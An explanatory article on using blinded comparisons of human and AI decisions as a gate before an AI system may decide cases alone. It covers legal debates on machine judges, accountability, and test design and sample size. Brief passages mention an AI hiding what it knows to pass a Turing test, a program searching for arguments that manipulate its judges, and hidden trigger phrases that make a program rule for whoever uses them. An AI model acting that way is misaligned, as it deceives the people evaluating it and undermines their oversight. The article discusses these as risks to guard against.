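# Blinded comparison of human and AI decisions as a test for automation

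## What is a blinded test for handing decisions to a machine?

A blinded test for automation determines whether a machine may take over a kind of decision from people. Reviewers compare pairs of decisions on the same case, one from a person and one from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and choose the better one. The review is blinded, meaning that reviewers do not know whether a person or a machine made each decision. If they choose the machine's decisions often enough, the system may decide such cases on its own. Otherwise, people continue to decide them. The test is therefore a deployment gate, a test that a system must pass before it may decide alone.

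In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Volokh (2019) proposed a contest of this kind for AI judges. Most of the evidence, however, comes from research that compared AI systems with doctors, law professors and many other professionals under blinded conditions. The results were not used to decide whether any system could work alone.

### Six steps in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office handles applications for emergency housing support. An official reads each file, grants or refuses the support, and writes a paragraph of reasons. The office has an AI system that can do the same, and its director wants to know whether the system could work without the official. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that US states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. The existing process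 in that programme also produces mistakes, with a national payment error rate, counting both overpayments and underpayments, of 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025.

The test takes six steps.

1. The office draws a random sample from the applications it actually receives. Staff who picked the files by hand might leave out the ones the system handles badly, and nobody can stretch a pass to kinds of case that never entered the sample. Research samples are often narrower than the work itself. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried out Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 100 patients of a Boston clinic. They excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints, and their participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients.

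2. The official and the system each decide every sampled case from the same file, and neither sees the other's work. In the Boston study this condition held only in part. The doctors received AMIE's chat transcript, including its list of possible diagnoses, before they saw the patient, so their own diagnoses may owe something to the machine's. The researchers did withhold AMIE's treatment plans. A cleaner arrangement appears in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), where the AI and practising audiologists consulted the same simulated patients under matched conditions.

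3. Someone who will not be judging strips out whatever could give away the source: names, file data, layout, perhaps length. Because AMIE tended to list more diagnoses than the doctors did, Brodeur and colleagues cut both lists to the same length for each patient. They also had a language model rewrite all the treatment plans into one template, and then checked 270 outputs by hand to make sure that the meaning had survived. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's comparison of AI and human work across 44 occupations, removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone. Experts could therefore still have guessed: OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Both choices have a cost, since heavy rewriting hides the source better but also alters the thing under review.

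4. A random draw settles, for each pair, which decision appears as A and which as B. Without it, a reviewer with a habit of favouring the first answer would favour one side throughout. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which compares four AI systems with one another, describes a typical screen: the question on top, two answers side by side in identical formatting and random positions, and no option selected beforehand.

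5. The reviewers read the file and both decisions, and record a choice. This can be slow work. In *GDPval* a single comparison took over an hour on average, and two human experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Studies also need a rule for careless answers, and the clinical-tools comparison threw out any rating that an evaluator had finished in under ten seconds.

6. The office applies a threshold that it wrote down before the first comparison, along with the number of comparisons and the treatment of ties. Only this step turns a comparison into a gate. An office that picked its threshold after seeing the results could nearly always find one that gave the answer it wanted.

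### The basic terms

Blinding comes from medical trials, where it can apply to several groups of people. CONSORT (2025), a reporting standard for randomised trials, requires researchers to state who was blinded (participants, care providers, outcome assessors or data analysts) and how. In the benefits office, the reviewer must be blind. The official may well know that a test is under way, and may therefore take more care than usual.

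A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two decisions on the same case is better. The main alternative is to score each decision separately against a list of criteria, as the four blinded raters in the audiology study did with a 21-item rubric. There is some evidence that choosing is easier to do well than scoring. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports an experiment in which practising attorneys assessed answers written at three levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they chose between pairs of answers, but barely did when they scored answers with a rubric. However, the higher-level answers in this experiment were better in every respect. Real decisions are often stronger on some points and weaker on others, and a choice between two of them does not record which.

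Some studies let reviewers declare a tie, meaning that neither decision is better, while others force a choice. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which reviewers prefer the machine's decision, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the *GDPval* results, notes that the public leaderboard shows two figures for this reason, one for wins and one for wins plus ties.

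The choice of cases matters just as much. A discordant case is one on which the human and the machine reach different decisions. Suppose the benefits office samples 200 applications, and the official and the system reach the same result on 150 of them. On the 50 discordant cases the reviewer prefers the system 22 times and the official 18 times, and calls 10 a tie. If the office also counts the 150 agreements as ties, the same reviews yield all of these win rates:

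| How ties count | 50 discordant cases | All 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Against the machine | 44% | 11% |
| As half a win | 54% | 51% |
| As a win | 64% | 91% |
| Left out | 55% | 55% |

One office could report "91 percent" and another "11 percent" for the same afternoon's work. Two decisions with the same result can also rest on very different reasons, so an office has to decide before the test whether reviewers will compare only the results or the reasons as well.

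The comparator is the human, or the human working with AI, against whom the office measures the machine. The test result depends heavily on who that is. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had sixteen contracts professors judge anonymous answers to the kind of question students bring to office hours. Ties weren't allowed, and the two AI models won 75 percent of their comparisons with human answers. The individual professors' win rates against the models ranged from about 3 percent to 51 percent. The models would therefore have won nearly every comparison in a test against the weakest professor, but only about half in a test against the strongest.

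Finally, concordance is the rate at which a reviewer agrees with the machine's decision, usually after seeing it. It differs from a win rate because a reviewer can agree with a decision but still prefer another if shown both. Medical papers also use the word differently. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses it for agreement between a submitted diagnosis and the reference diagnosis, which measures accuracy.

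### Tests that resemble the gate

In an accuracy test, which can also be blind, examiners mark the machine's answers against known correct answers. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested an OpenAI model on the legal-citation exams that student law reviews set for their applicants, with its answers formatted like the applicants' answers. The law reviews graded them by the usual rubric and, where feasible, without knowing their source. The graders did not have to choose between two answers, because the citation rules determine which answers are correct.

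The Boston researchers ran an accuracy test alongside their blinded comparison. Eight weeks after each visit, a panel of doctors worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. AMIE's list of diagnoses included it in 88 of 98 cases, and AMIE's first choice matched it in 55. The blinded evaluators found the diagnosis lists of AMIE and the doctors similar in quality, but rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Checking AMIE's answers against a reference diagnosis could not have shown that difference in treatment plans. The accuracy figure is also less reliable than it looks, because in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference diagnosis was itself a clinician's judgment.

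An outcome trial tracks what happens to people after a decision. The benefits office could assign applications at random to the official or to the system, then count how many applicants in each group had lost their homes a year later. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) describes well-designed randomised trials as "the most reliable evidence" on the benefits of healthcare interventions. A blinded choice between two documents is weaker evidence about benefit. But in a trial, some applicants must live with the machine's decisions before anyone knows whether those decisions are good.

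Some studies combine parts of both designs. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 patient visits in Kenya without knowing which visits were in the group with AI support. The study compared ratings between groups of visits, and the physicians never saw two decisions on the same patient.

Supervisory approval is the arrangement most likely to be mistaken for a test that a machine must pass before it takes over decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, defines human oversight as a person actively monitoring an automated system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. EDPS (2025) treats oversight during live operation as the most consequential kind. Nevada's employment agency has chosen this model for appeals over unemployment benefits. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will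 use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes how a Google system reads the evidence from the hearing and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must sign. The agency tried the system on old appeals, under a contract requiring that state workers judge nine out of ten of its decisions correct. A later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent says the tool is now in use.

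Nevada set a pass mark for correctness in advance, but nobody had to choose between two unlabelled rulings. In daily operation, the referee sees one draft, knows that a machine wrote it, and must do extra work to reject it. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that human reviewers could trust the AI's decision too much. A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from good drafts or from tired referees. A blinded reviewer cannot defer to the machine because they don't know which decision is the machine's.

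The Turing test is also blinded, but it asks the judge which party is human, not which made the better decision. In the original game, described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must say which is which. Turing then lets a machine take the man's part. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a modern version with five-minute chats. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36 percent of the time without that persona. Jones and Bergen also call these figures win rates, but they measure success at passing for human. Interrogators were best at spotting the machine when they relied on signs such as a witness not knowing something, so a machine can do better in this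 game by hiding what it knows. In the benefits office, hiding knowledge would produce worse decisions, so a machine that did it should lose the comparison.

A study can ask the same reviewers which work is the AI's and which is better. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 experienced clinicians answered these questions separately for five pairs of medical case reports each, with one report in each pair written by AI and the other published. They preferred the AI's report more often. Twenty-six of the 32 identified the AI's report in at most three of their five pairs, as many as would be expected if all 32 had guessed at random. In a test for automation, the authorship question is useful only as a check on the blinding. Brodeur and colleagues included it for that purpose, and their evaluators guessed the source correctly 59 percent of the time, with a margin of error that just includes chance.

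### When a blinded comparison is attractive

The method appeals most where no agreed right answer exists. Salinas and colleagues chose contract law because two opposing answers to a legal question can both be good, which rules out marking against an answer key. Experts can still tell better work from worse, but unless they share a standard, the win rate will mostly reflect who happened to be on the panel. The researchers therefore measured how often professors who saw the same pair of answers made the same choice. The professors agreed more often than a shared liking for AI answers would explain, and agreement was highest, at about 77 percent, on open-ended policy questions.

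The other reason to use a blinded test is that outcomes can take a long time to appear. The Boston researchers waited only eight weeks for a final diagnosis. A housing office might wait years to learn whether a refusal was a mistake, and it would never learn how the same applicant would have fared under the opposite decision. Reviewers can compare the human's and the machine's decisions within days.

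Much of the work in a benefits office doesn't need a blinded test. Checking whether an applicant's income falls below the legal limit is arithmetic, for example, and an accuracy test will show whether the system gets it right. An office might have reason to ask a blinded reviewer about decisions that require judgment, such as whether a family's circumstances amount to hardship.

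## Why should winning a blind comparison entitle a machine to decide?

Suppose the benefits office runs its test on hardship cases, and the reviewers prefer the machine's decisions. Before handing over the work, the director still needs grounds for three claims: that the machine decides at least as well as the officials do, that it is entitled to decide such cases, and that someone will answer for its errors. Each can be true without the others. For example, a retired judge might decide a case better than the sitting judge but has no authority to decide it.

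Volokh argues that evidence about the quality of a machine's decisions should matter most. He sees little reason in principle not to let a program decide once its owners can protect it from tampering and it regularly persuades the people who evaluate it.

### From drafter to judge

He evaluates a program by its output and ignores its method. If a program diagnoses illness reliably enough, hospitals should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. He applies the same standard to judging, but adds that the program must explain its decisions in written opinions, not just announce them. People may trust a human judge because of the judge's character or oath of office, but they can evaluate a machine only by its written reasons.

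Volokh calls the contest the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill, won, and died from the effort. A program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, such as translating ten passages. Where no objective measure exists, ten experts evaluate all the work without knowing which contestant is the machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. Volokh leaves open how many of the experts must agree, and a cautious institution could require a supermajority.

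John Henry beat the steam drill, but his victory made no practical difference because the railway could not hire a whole crew of men like him. The drill only had to beat the crews the railway could hire. For the same reason, Volokh's test compares the program with the average person who would otherwise do the job, a standard he calls the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". This standard is higher for more senior posts, so a program considered for the US Supreme Court has to match experienced appellate judges, not the usual candidates for a state trial court.

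A simple win rate gives every comparison the same weight, so it can hide how bad the worst decisions are. Writing about court interpreters, Volokh says that a machine's mistakes should be no more frequent and no more serious than a human's, since translating "I didn't do it" as "I did it" is far worse than a clumsy phrase. A housing system could win 60 percent of its comparisons by writing slightly clearer letters and lose the other 40 percent by turning away families with nowhere to sleep.

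The experts need a criterion for evaluating legal judgments, and Volokh chooses persuasion. They disagree about what makes a decision fair, wise or correct, but each can say whether an opinion persuaded them. In his sketch of a machine judge, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*, for every possible result *r*. It then estimates how persuasive the experts would find each opinion, *P(M(r))*, and adopts the result with the highest score. A program that writes winning arguments for lawyers would therefore already be most of a machine judge. He expects this to be the most controversial claim in the essay.

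The last step is promotion, as when a law firm checks every draft a junior lawyer writes until it makes that lawyer a partner and largely stops checking. One overall evaluation replaces many small ones. Volokh would treat a program that drafts opinions the same way once human judges almost never need to revise its drafts and it has also won a blinded contest. For lawyers' briefs, he also suggests comparing the program's unedited work with the same work after a human editor has improved it. If a blinded panel finds no difference, the editor may no longer be worth the cost. In the benefits office, the equivalent test would compare the machine with an official working from its draft, who is probably harder to beat than an official working alone.

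Volokh does not use persuasion as the test for questions of fact, such as whether a witness is lying. For those, he would give human judges and the program recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later. He concedes that such cases are not fully representative, since many real disputes are never resolved with certainty. A housing office has the same problem when it must establish whether an applicant has really separated from a partner, which reviewers cannot settle by choosing the better paragraph.

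### Does persuading experts show that a decision is correct?

Persuasive people can be wrong, and some manipulate their audience. Volokh discusses this worry under the heading "Persuasion Anxiety" and answers it by filling the panel with retired judges, who have spent decades resisting trained persuaders. If they accept an opinion's reasoning, he asks, what more could anyone want from whoever drafted it? This is a good reply to the worry about crude appeals to emotion. It is weaker against a mistake the judges share, or against a program that has tried thousands of arguments to find the one that works on them, which the human advocates they are used to cannot do.

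Volokh admits that judges who develop the law often have to predict how a new rule will work, and that a panel may prefer the machine's prediction only because the panel makes the same errors. He still considers the contest the best measure available, because the people who choose human judges have equally limited foresight. That defence is reasonable when nobody will ever learn which prediction was right, but if an office can eventually check the predictions, the results should override the panel's verdict.

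Hasday (2025) argues in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that persuasiveness should not be used as a proxy for accuracy. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, and an officer stops a father with a baby stroller. You are sure he deserves no penalty. A long, skilful opinion against him makes the case look closer than you had thought, but you still disagree with it. A one-line opinion in his favour does not change your view at all, though you think it is right, so the more persuasive opinion is the wrong one.

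The example is a weaker objection to Volokh than it first appears. He says in a footnote that an opinion persuades if the evaluator ends up agreeing with it, even if the evaluator needed no convincing. By that definition, the one-line opinion persuades you and the long one does not. But the example does show a risk in how a blinded test is worded. If the benefits office asks which decision is better, some reviewers will reward the long opinion for its craft. To follow Volokh, the office would have to ask reviewers which result they accept after reading both opinions.

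Hasday also doubts that people would agree on who the experts are, since Americans have long distrusted "blue-ribbon" panels. Volokh partly accepts this. He expects panels with different legal philosophies to choose different machine judges, and suggests that elected politicians might sit on the panel or that voters might elect its members. The win rate would then partly measure how well the machine fits the values of whoever chose the panel. That may be acceptable for a constitutional court, where politicians already choose judges who fit their values, but it would be odd in a benefits office, where the law is supposed to be the same for every applicant.

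### Measuring accuracy instead

Hasday describes three ways to show that a machine is more accurate than a human judge. One is consensus, where everyone concerned accepts that it is. His example is the automated umpire that calls balls and strikes in minor-league baseball. Human umpires get about 8 percent of these calls wrong, and even opponents of the automated system concede that it is more accurate. No machine judge has that kind of acceptance in court.

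The comparison path requires people to agree on what a decision is for, choose a measure of success, and show that the machine scores higher. Supporters of bail algorithms say they have done this by counting how many released defendants miss a court date or get arrested again. Critics answer that people also miss court because of a medical emergency or a sick child, and that arrest figures partly reflect where the police patrol. Hasday thinks the argument fails at the first step in most areas of law. Lawyers do not agree on the purpose of tort law, for instance, so nobody can measure how well a judge serves it.

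Hasday therefore proposes measuring how often a higher court agrees with the decision, a method that could apply more widely. Courts would assign cases at random to human and machine judges of the same rank, send a random sample of their decisions to a higher court, and compare the rates of agreement. The sample must be random because the cases people choose to appeal are unusual. He would leave out cases in which the higher court overturned a precedent that the lower judge had to follow.

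Hasday uses the US Board of Immigration Appeals as his worked example. The Board has 23 members, who each decide an estimated five appeals per working day. In 2005, one federal appeals court noted that it had reversed the Board, in whole or in part, in 40 percent of cases over the past year. Hasday would promote some members to a new reviewing court, fill their seats with machine judges, and have the new court review decisions by both the human and the machine judges. He would keep some human judges at the lower level permanently so that the comparison could continue.

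This proposal settles who the experts are, because the legal system has already decided whose judgment prevails. However, a machine can score well by predicting the higher court's mistakes. Hasday himself quotes Justice Robert Jackson's remark that the Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final. The reviewing judges would also have to work blind, since a judge who dislikes machines might reverse them more often. A housing office could similarly send its appeal tribunal a random sample of decisions with the decision-makers' names removed. If the tribunal kept overturning decisions that the office's reviewers had preferred, the office would know that its reviewers were using the wrong criteria.

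The process path rests on the Condorcet Jury Theorem. If several judges face a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its advantage grows as more judges are added. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75 percent. A machine that could predict how every judge in a district would rule, and followed the majority, should therefore do better than one judge picked at random.

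Turning predictions into a majority is harder than it sounds. Hasday imagines that judges A and B would each grant a motion with a probability of two-thirds, while judge C would certainly deny it. A count of likely votes gives two to one for granting. But a judge drawn at random from the three would deny the motion with a probability of five-ninths:

(1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 1) = 5/9

He prefers the second calculation in theory, though he warns that it may give predictable judges too much influence. The theorem also applies only if the judges are independent. If they all learned the same misreading of a rule, both the majority and the machine would repeat it.

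Decisions can be judged by their predictability as well as their persuasiveness and accuracy. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a country where citizens can ask a machine judge in advance whether an action is legal, and the answer binds the machine later. He values predictability above all, and argues that anyone who believes judges should follow the text of the law must do the same. Even if predictability matters less than he claims, a blinded comparison can overlook it, because reviewers who read one case at a time could prefer the machine in every pair and never notice that it treats two identical applicants differently. Volokh suggests checking for one form of this problem by giving the program the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex. Nobody can reliably do that with a human judge, who would remember the first version.

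### May a machine decide?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes an objection that no win rate could answer, because it grants that the machine's rulings may be indistinguishable from a good human judge's. Suppose a court orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. A Martian who can track every particle in the universe could have predicted the order from physics alone, and a "syntax monster" could have predicted it from patterns in earlier texts. Either could replace the judge and produce the same document. But if Tom asked for the real basis of the decision, he would get an account of particles or word patterns, which is not even an attempt to justify taking his money.

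On this view, AI systems decide by correlation, as the monster does. They can give excellent reasons for a ruling, but those reasons are not why they reached it. A market forecast may rest on correlations, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that a legal judgment may not, because any decent legal system expects judges to decide for reasons that at least aim to justify the result.

Volokh says a machine judge should give reasons that support its decision, but need not explain how it reached it. He adds that human judges often cannot say why they believed a witness either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that many disputes have no single right answer before a court decides them. In those disputes, the outcome is right partly because it was reached by reasoning, and arguments added afterwards cannot make up for a lack of reasoning. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that if human judges also decide without reasons, this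 is a fault in human courts too and does not justify using machines. Juries are a harder case for this argument because they give no reasons at all, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that this objection is powerful.

The argument depends heavily on its claim that every AI system, now or in future, can only correlate. Ebrahimi Afrouzi models such systems on a program that moderates social media by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag. The claim is less clearly true of a system that works through a case in writing before it answers. If such a system refuses housing support, citing the applicant's savings, and grants it as soon as someone corrects the savings figure, the stated reason seems to have affected the decision. An office could run this check on many cases, changing the fact behind each stated reason to see whether the result changes too. A blinded comparison of finished decisions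 cannot show this. A critic could still call the system's response to the change another learned correlation, and no experiment on its output would then settle the dispute.

Even if the objection succeeds, it does not apply to everything a benefits office does. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not object to breathalysers or traffic lights, because the requirement is set by law and the device only supplies a reading. The office's income check seems similar, unlike its judgments about hardship. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also does not accept that a long backlog forces the choice, since governments create backlogs by underfunding the courts and could fund them properly.

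A more practical objection is that people may not accept a machine's authority. Blinding hides the machine from the reviewers, but not from the applicant who loses. Volokh agrees that public rejection might be reason enough not to use machine judges, even if the public's view is irrational. He expects attitudes to soften, and cites polls in which 26 percent of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation in 1969 and 60 percent in 1978. Hasday warns that much of the public may not tolerate robot judges if they could be materially less accurate. He cites *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), a study by Chen and colleagues of whether people find robot judges fair, and adds that they discuss the possibility of more accurate robot judges without saying how anyone could show that they are more accurate.

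A popular machine would also need legal authority to decide. Volokh reads the US Constitution as assuming human judges, so he thinks machine judges would generally need an amendment, which requires broad support. He would also let the public reserve its most divisive questions for an all-human council. On his account, a legislature or the voters must still grant the machine authority, and winning the contest gives them a good reason to do so.

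### Who answers for the errors?

Volokh treats a judge's personal responsibility as a means to an end. He thinks nothing of value is lost if a machine produces better results without it. But responsibility also matters after a bad result, when someone has to explain the decision, reverse it, and perhaps pay for the harm. A system that wins 70 percent of its comparisons, with no ties allowed, loses the other 30 percent. The people in those cases need someone to turn to, and the test doesn't determine who that is.

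Promoting a program also differs from promoting a lawyer because one program might decide every case in a jurisdiction, so hacking it would be far more rewarding than bribing a single judge. Volokh also worries about hidden glitches, such as a phrase that makes the program rule for whoever uses it. If the public can run the program, campaigners can search it for bias, but litigants can also try thousands of versions of their story until one works. He suggests having several independently built programs vote, so that a flaw in one wouldn't decide the case. Reviewers are unlikely to find such flaws in a random sample of ordinary applications, because hardly any of the applicants have had a reason to look for them yet.

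Ebrahimi Afrouzi doubts that a right of appeal to a person would be a useful safeguard. Every losing party could appeal on the ground that the machine had no real reasons, so human judges would either redo all the work or, being overworked, simply approve what the machine had written. Hasday sketches the reverse arrangement, modelled on a baseball rule that lets teams challenge an umpire's call. A human judge decides first, and the losing side may appeal to the machine, but pays the other side's legal fees or some other penalty if the machine agrees with the judge. The penalty should discourage appeals unless the judge has made a clear mistake. The arrangement would suit companies better than people applying for emergency housing, who could not afford the penalty.

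Before a benefits office lets a system decide its first real case, the office therefore has to name the person who can suspend the system, the body that will hear appeals, and the budget for compensating families the system wrongly turns away. No reviewer can do this for the office.

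## How is the test designed, and how many comparisons does it need?

Once the benefits office has decided who will be accountable for the system's errors, it can design the test and work out how many comparisons the test needs.

### Which cases to sample

The office starts with a random sample of real applications, but it will learn little from most of them. In routine work the official and the system usually reach the same result, and a reviewer who sees two grants of the same support can only compare the wording. If the office cares mainly about results, both sides should decide the whole sample and reviewers should see only the discordant cases, where the results differ. Reviewers will then never see an application that the official and the system both wrongly refused. A separate legal check on a few of the agreed cases would cover that gap.

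A random sample will also contain few unusual applications, such as those from people fleeing violence. The office can sample extra ones, as long as it reports their results separately and weights them in the overall score by their true share of all applications.

The sample should consist of applications as they arrived, before an official clarified or corrected anything. Phoning a landlord to clear up a date is part of the official's job, and a sample of completed files would leave that work out of the test. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues gave models the full context of each task in the prompt and excluded work that depended on talking to other people. The models did worse when they were given less context.

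AI systems can answer the same task differently each time they run, so *GDPval* collected three outputs per task. An office that would send out the system's first answer should test that answer, not the best of several.

### The comparator

If the office picks an official at random for each case, it measures the system against its average worker, as Volokh proposes. Many studies use stronger comparators. The professionals in *GDPval* had 14 years of experience on average and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. A model that loses narrowly to them might still beat the person who would otherwise do the job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, warn that researchers could also pick weak human comparators on purpose to make a language model look good, and they admit that their statistical test cannot fully prevent this.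 They recommend publishing who the humans were and how far they agreed with one another.

An official who works with the AI is not always the hardest comparator to beat. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured both the radiologists and the AI against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Their performance improved when the predictions were confident and worsened when they were uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image.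 Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

The AI in that study was an image classifier from 2019, and officials might make better use of a system that gives reasons for its decisions. But the office can't assume that officials decide better with AI than alone. It has to measure both and use the better result as the standard for the system.

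The clinical history, by contrast, improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and the AI never saw it. If officials normally know things that are not in the file, a test that gives both sides only the file makes the officials look worse than they are.

### Reviewers and ties

Single reviewers are unreliable. *SoK* cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, one professor's grades reached 0.58 and the average of all 17 reached 0.96. A standard formula for averaging graders gives about 0.81 for a panel of three:

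3 × 0.58 / (1 + 2 × 0.58) = 0.81

A panel therefore gives a better verdict on each case. The office, however, wants to estimate a win rate over many cases, and for that purpose a vote on a new case is worth more than another vote on an old one. Reviewers of the same case tend to agree, so their votes partly repeat each other. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the number of votes has to grow to make up for the repetition. With *m* reviewers per case and a correlation *r* between their votes, it is

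1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With three reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so three votes on one case carry as much information as 1.9 votes on separate cases. In *GDPval*, three experts graded each of three outputs on 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If the nine comparisons on each task had a correlation of 0.3, all 1,980 would carry as much information as about 580 independent ones.

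The office should also spread the work over many reviewers, so that one person's taste does not count hundreds of times.

The test should let reviewers declare ties. A reviewer who sees no difference but has to choose will guess, and guesses pull the result towards 50 percent. The simplest scoring rule gives the AI 1 point for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, so an average of 50 percent means parity.

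Half-points for ties are safe only if the office scores just the discordant cases. Suppose the human and the machine agree on 92 percent of cases, the office counts each of those as a tie, and the pass mark is 45 percent. A machine that lost every discordant case would still score 46 percent from the half-points and pass.

### Choosing or scoring

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that attorneys ranked answers better by choosing between them than by scoring them with a rubric. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels to each of 30 tasks typical of large commercial law firms, telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities such as precision and nuance. The 51 attorneys alternated between the two methods from task to task.

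When the lawyers chose between two answers, they preferred the higher-level one 66.9 percent of the time, with no ties allowed. When they scored answers with a rubric, the higher-level one got the better score 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers also pooled all the judgments on each task and measured how well the resulting order matched the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for scoring.

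The gap in the pooled figures is large because individual mistakes cancel out when many people choose, as long as most people tend to choose correctly. Pooling cannot help a rubric whose criteria don't capture the difference between levels. Answers from different levels earned the same points on about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons.

The most serious objection concerns length, because the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 repeat comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3 percent to 43.7 percent. To divide the original advantage into a part *L* that goes with length and a remainder *Q*, the researchers assumed that being longer helps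 an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. Some of that may reflect real quality, since a longer legal answer can cover more of the problem. But experienced lawyers preferred the weaker answer more than half the time when it was longer, and a housing system can easily write long paragraphs.

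The rubrics may also have been poor, and *SoK* points out that nobody had checked them against graded answers. It cites a study of four American law exams in which GPT-5, using the professor's rubric, agreed with the professor no better when it compared pairs of answers than when it scored them. Any bare choice also produces no reasons, and it shows only which decision the reviewer prefers, even when both are unlawful refusals.

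The office can meet most of these objections by combining the methods. Reviewers choose first, and only that choice counts toward the score. They then write a sentence explaining it and tick any faults on a short list that are unacceptable even in a winning decision, such as applying the wrong legal test. In *GDPval*, experts' written justifications showed that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

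### Better, or not much worse?

A superiority test must show that the machine is better than the comparator, while a non-inferiority test only has to show that it is not worse by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. YHEC (2021), a report on non-inferiority trials in health care, defines the margin as the smallest clinically important difference. Medicine uses these trials mainly where a superiority trial is not feasible, for instance because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, explains when they are appropriate.

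The European Medicines Agency (EMA) says that the margin must fit the particular clinical context and that no rule covers every situation. A benefits office can at least express its margin as a number of applications. Suppose it will accept a true score of just over 45 percent, and 80 of every 1,000 applications are discordant. If there are no ties, reviewers would prefer the official's decision in about 44 of the 80 and the system's in about 36. The office would therefore accept a net loss of up to eight better decisions per 1,000 applications.

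That could be a fair exchange if the system cut the wait for emergency housing from weeks to hours, because the applicants who bear the loss would also benefit. If the system only saved the office money, a superiority test would be easier to defend.

Margins can also add up over repeated tests. If the office later tests each new version against the last approved system instead of against officials, each version could be slightly worse than the one before and still pass. After several tests, the system could be well below the original human standard. The office should therefore keep some officials deciding cases, as Hasday suggests for the human judges on the immigration board.

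### How many comparisons?

Suppose the office chooses a margin of five points. It wants to show that the machine's true score is above 45 percent, and it expects the true score to be 50. It accepts a 2.5 percent chance of passing a machine whose true score is exactly 45 percent. It also wants 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of passing a machine that really is as good as the official. The number of independent comparisons is

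*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 10.5 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,051

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5 percent error and the 1.28 from the 90 percent power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison that the machine is equally likely to win or lose. Ties make the score vary less, so if a fifth of comparisons were ties, 841 would be enough. With 1,051 comparisons, the uncertainty on either side of the result is about three points, so the machine passes if it scores about 48 percent or more.

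With three reviewers per case and a correlation of 0.3, the office needs 1.6 times as many judgments, or 1,682 on 561 discordant cases. If 8 percent of routine cases are discordant, the office must have about 7,000 applications decided twice to find them. The margin has by far the largest effect on these numbers, since halving it quadruples them.

| Margin | Independent comparisons | Discordant cases, three reviewers each | Applications decided twice |
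|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 263 | 141 | about 1,800 |
| 5 points | 1,051 | 561 | about 7,000 |
| 2.5 points | 4,203 | 2,242 | about 28,000 |

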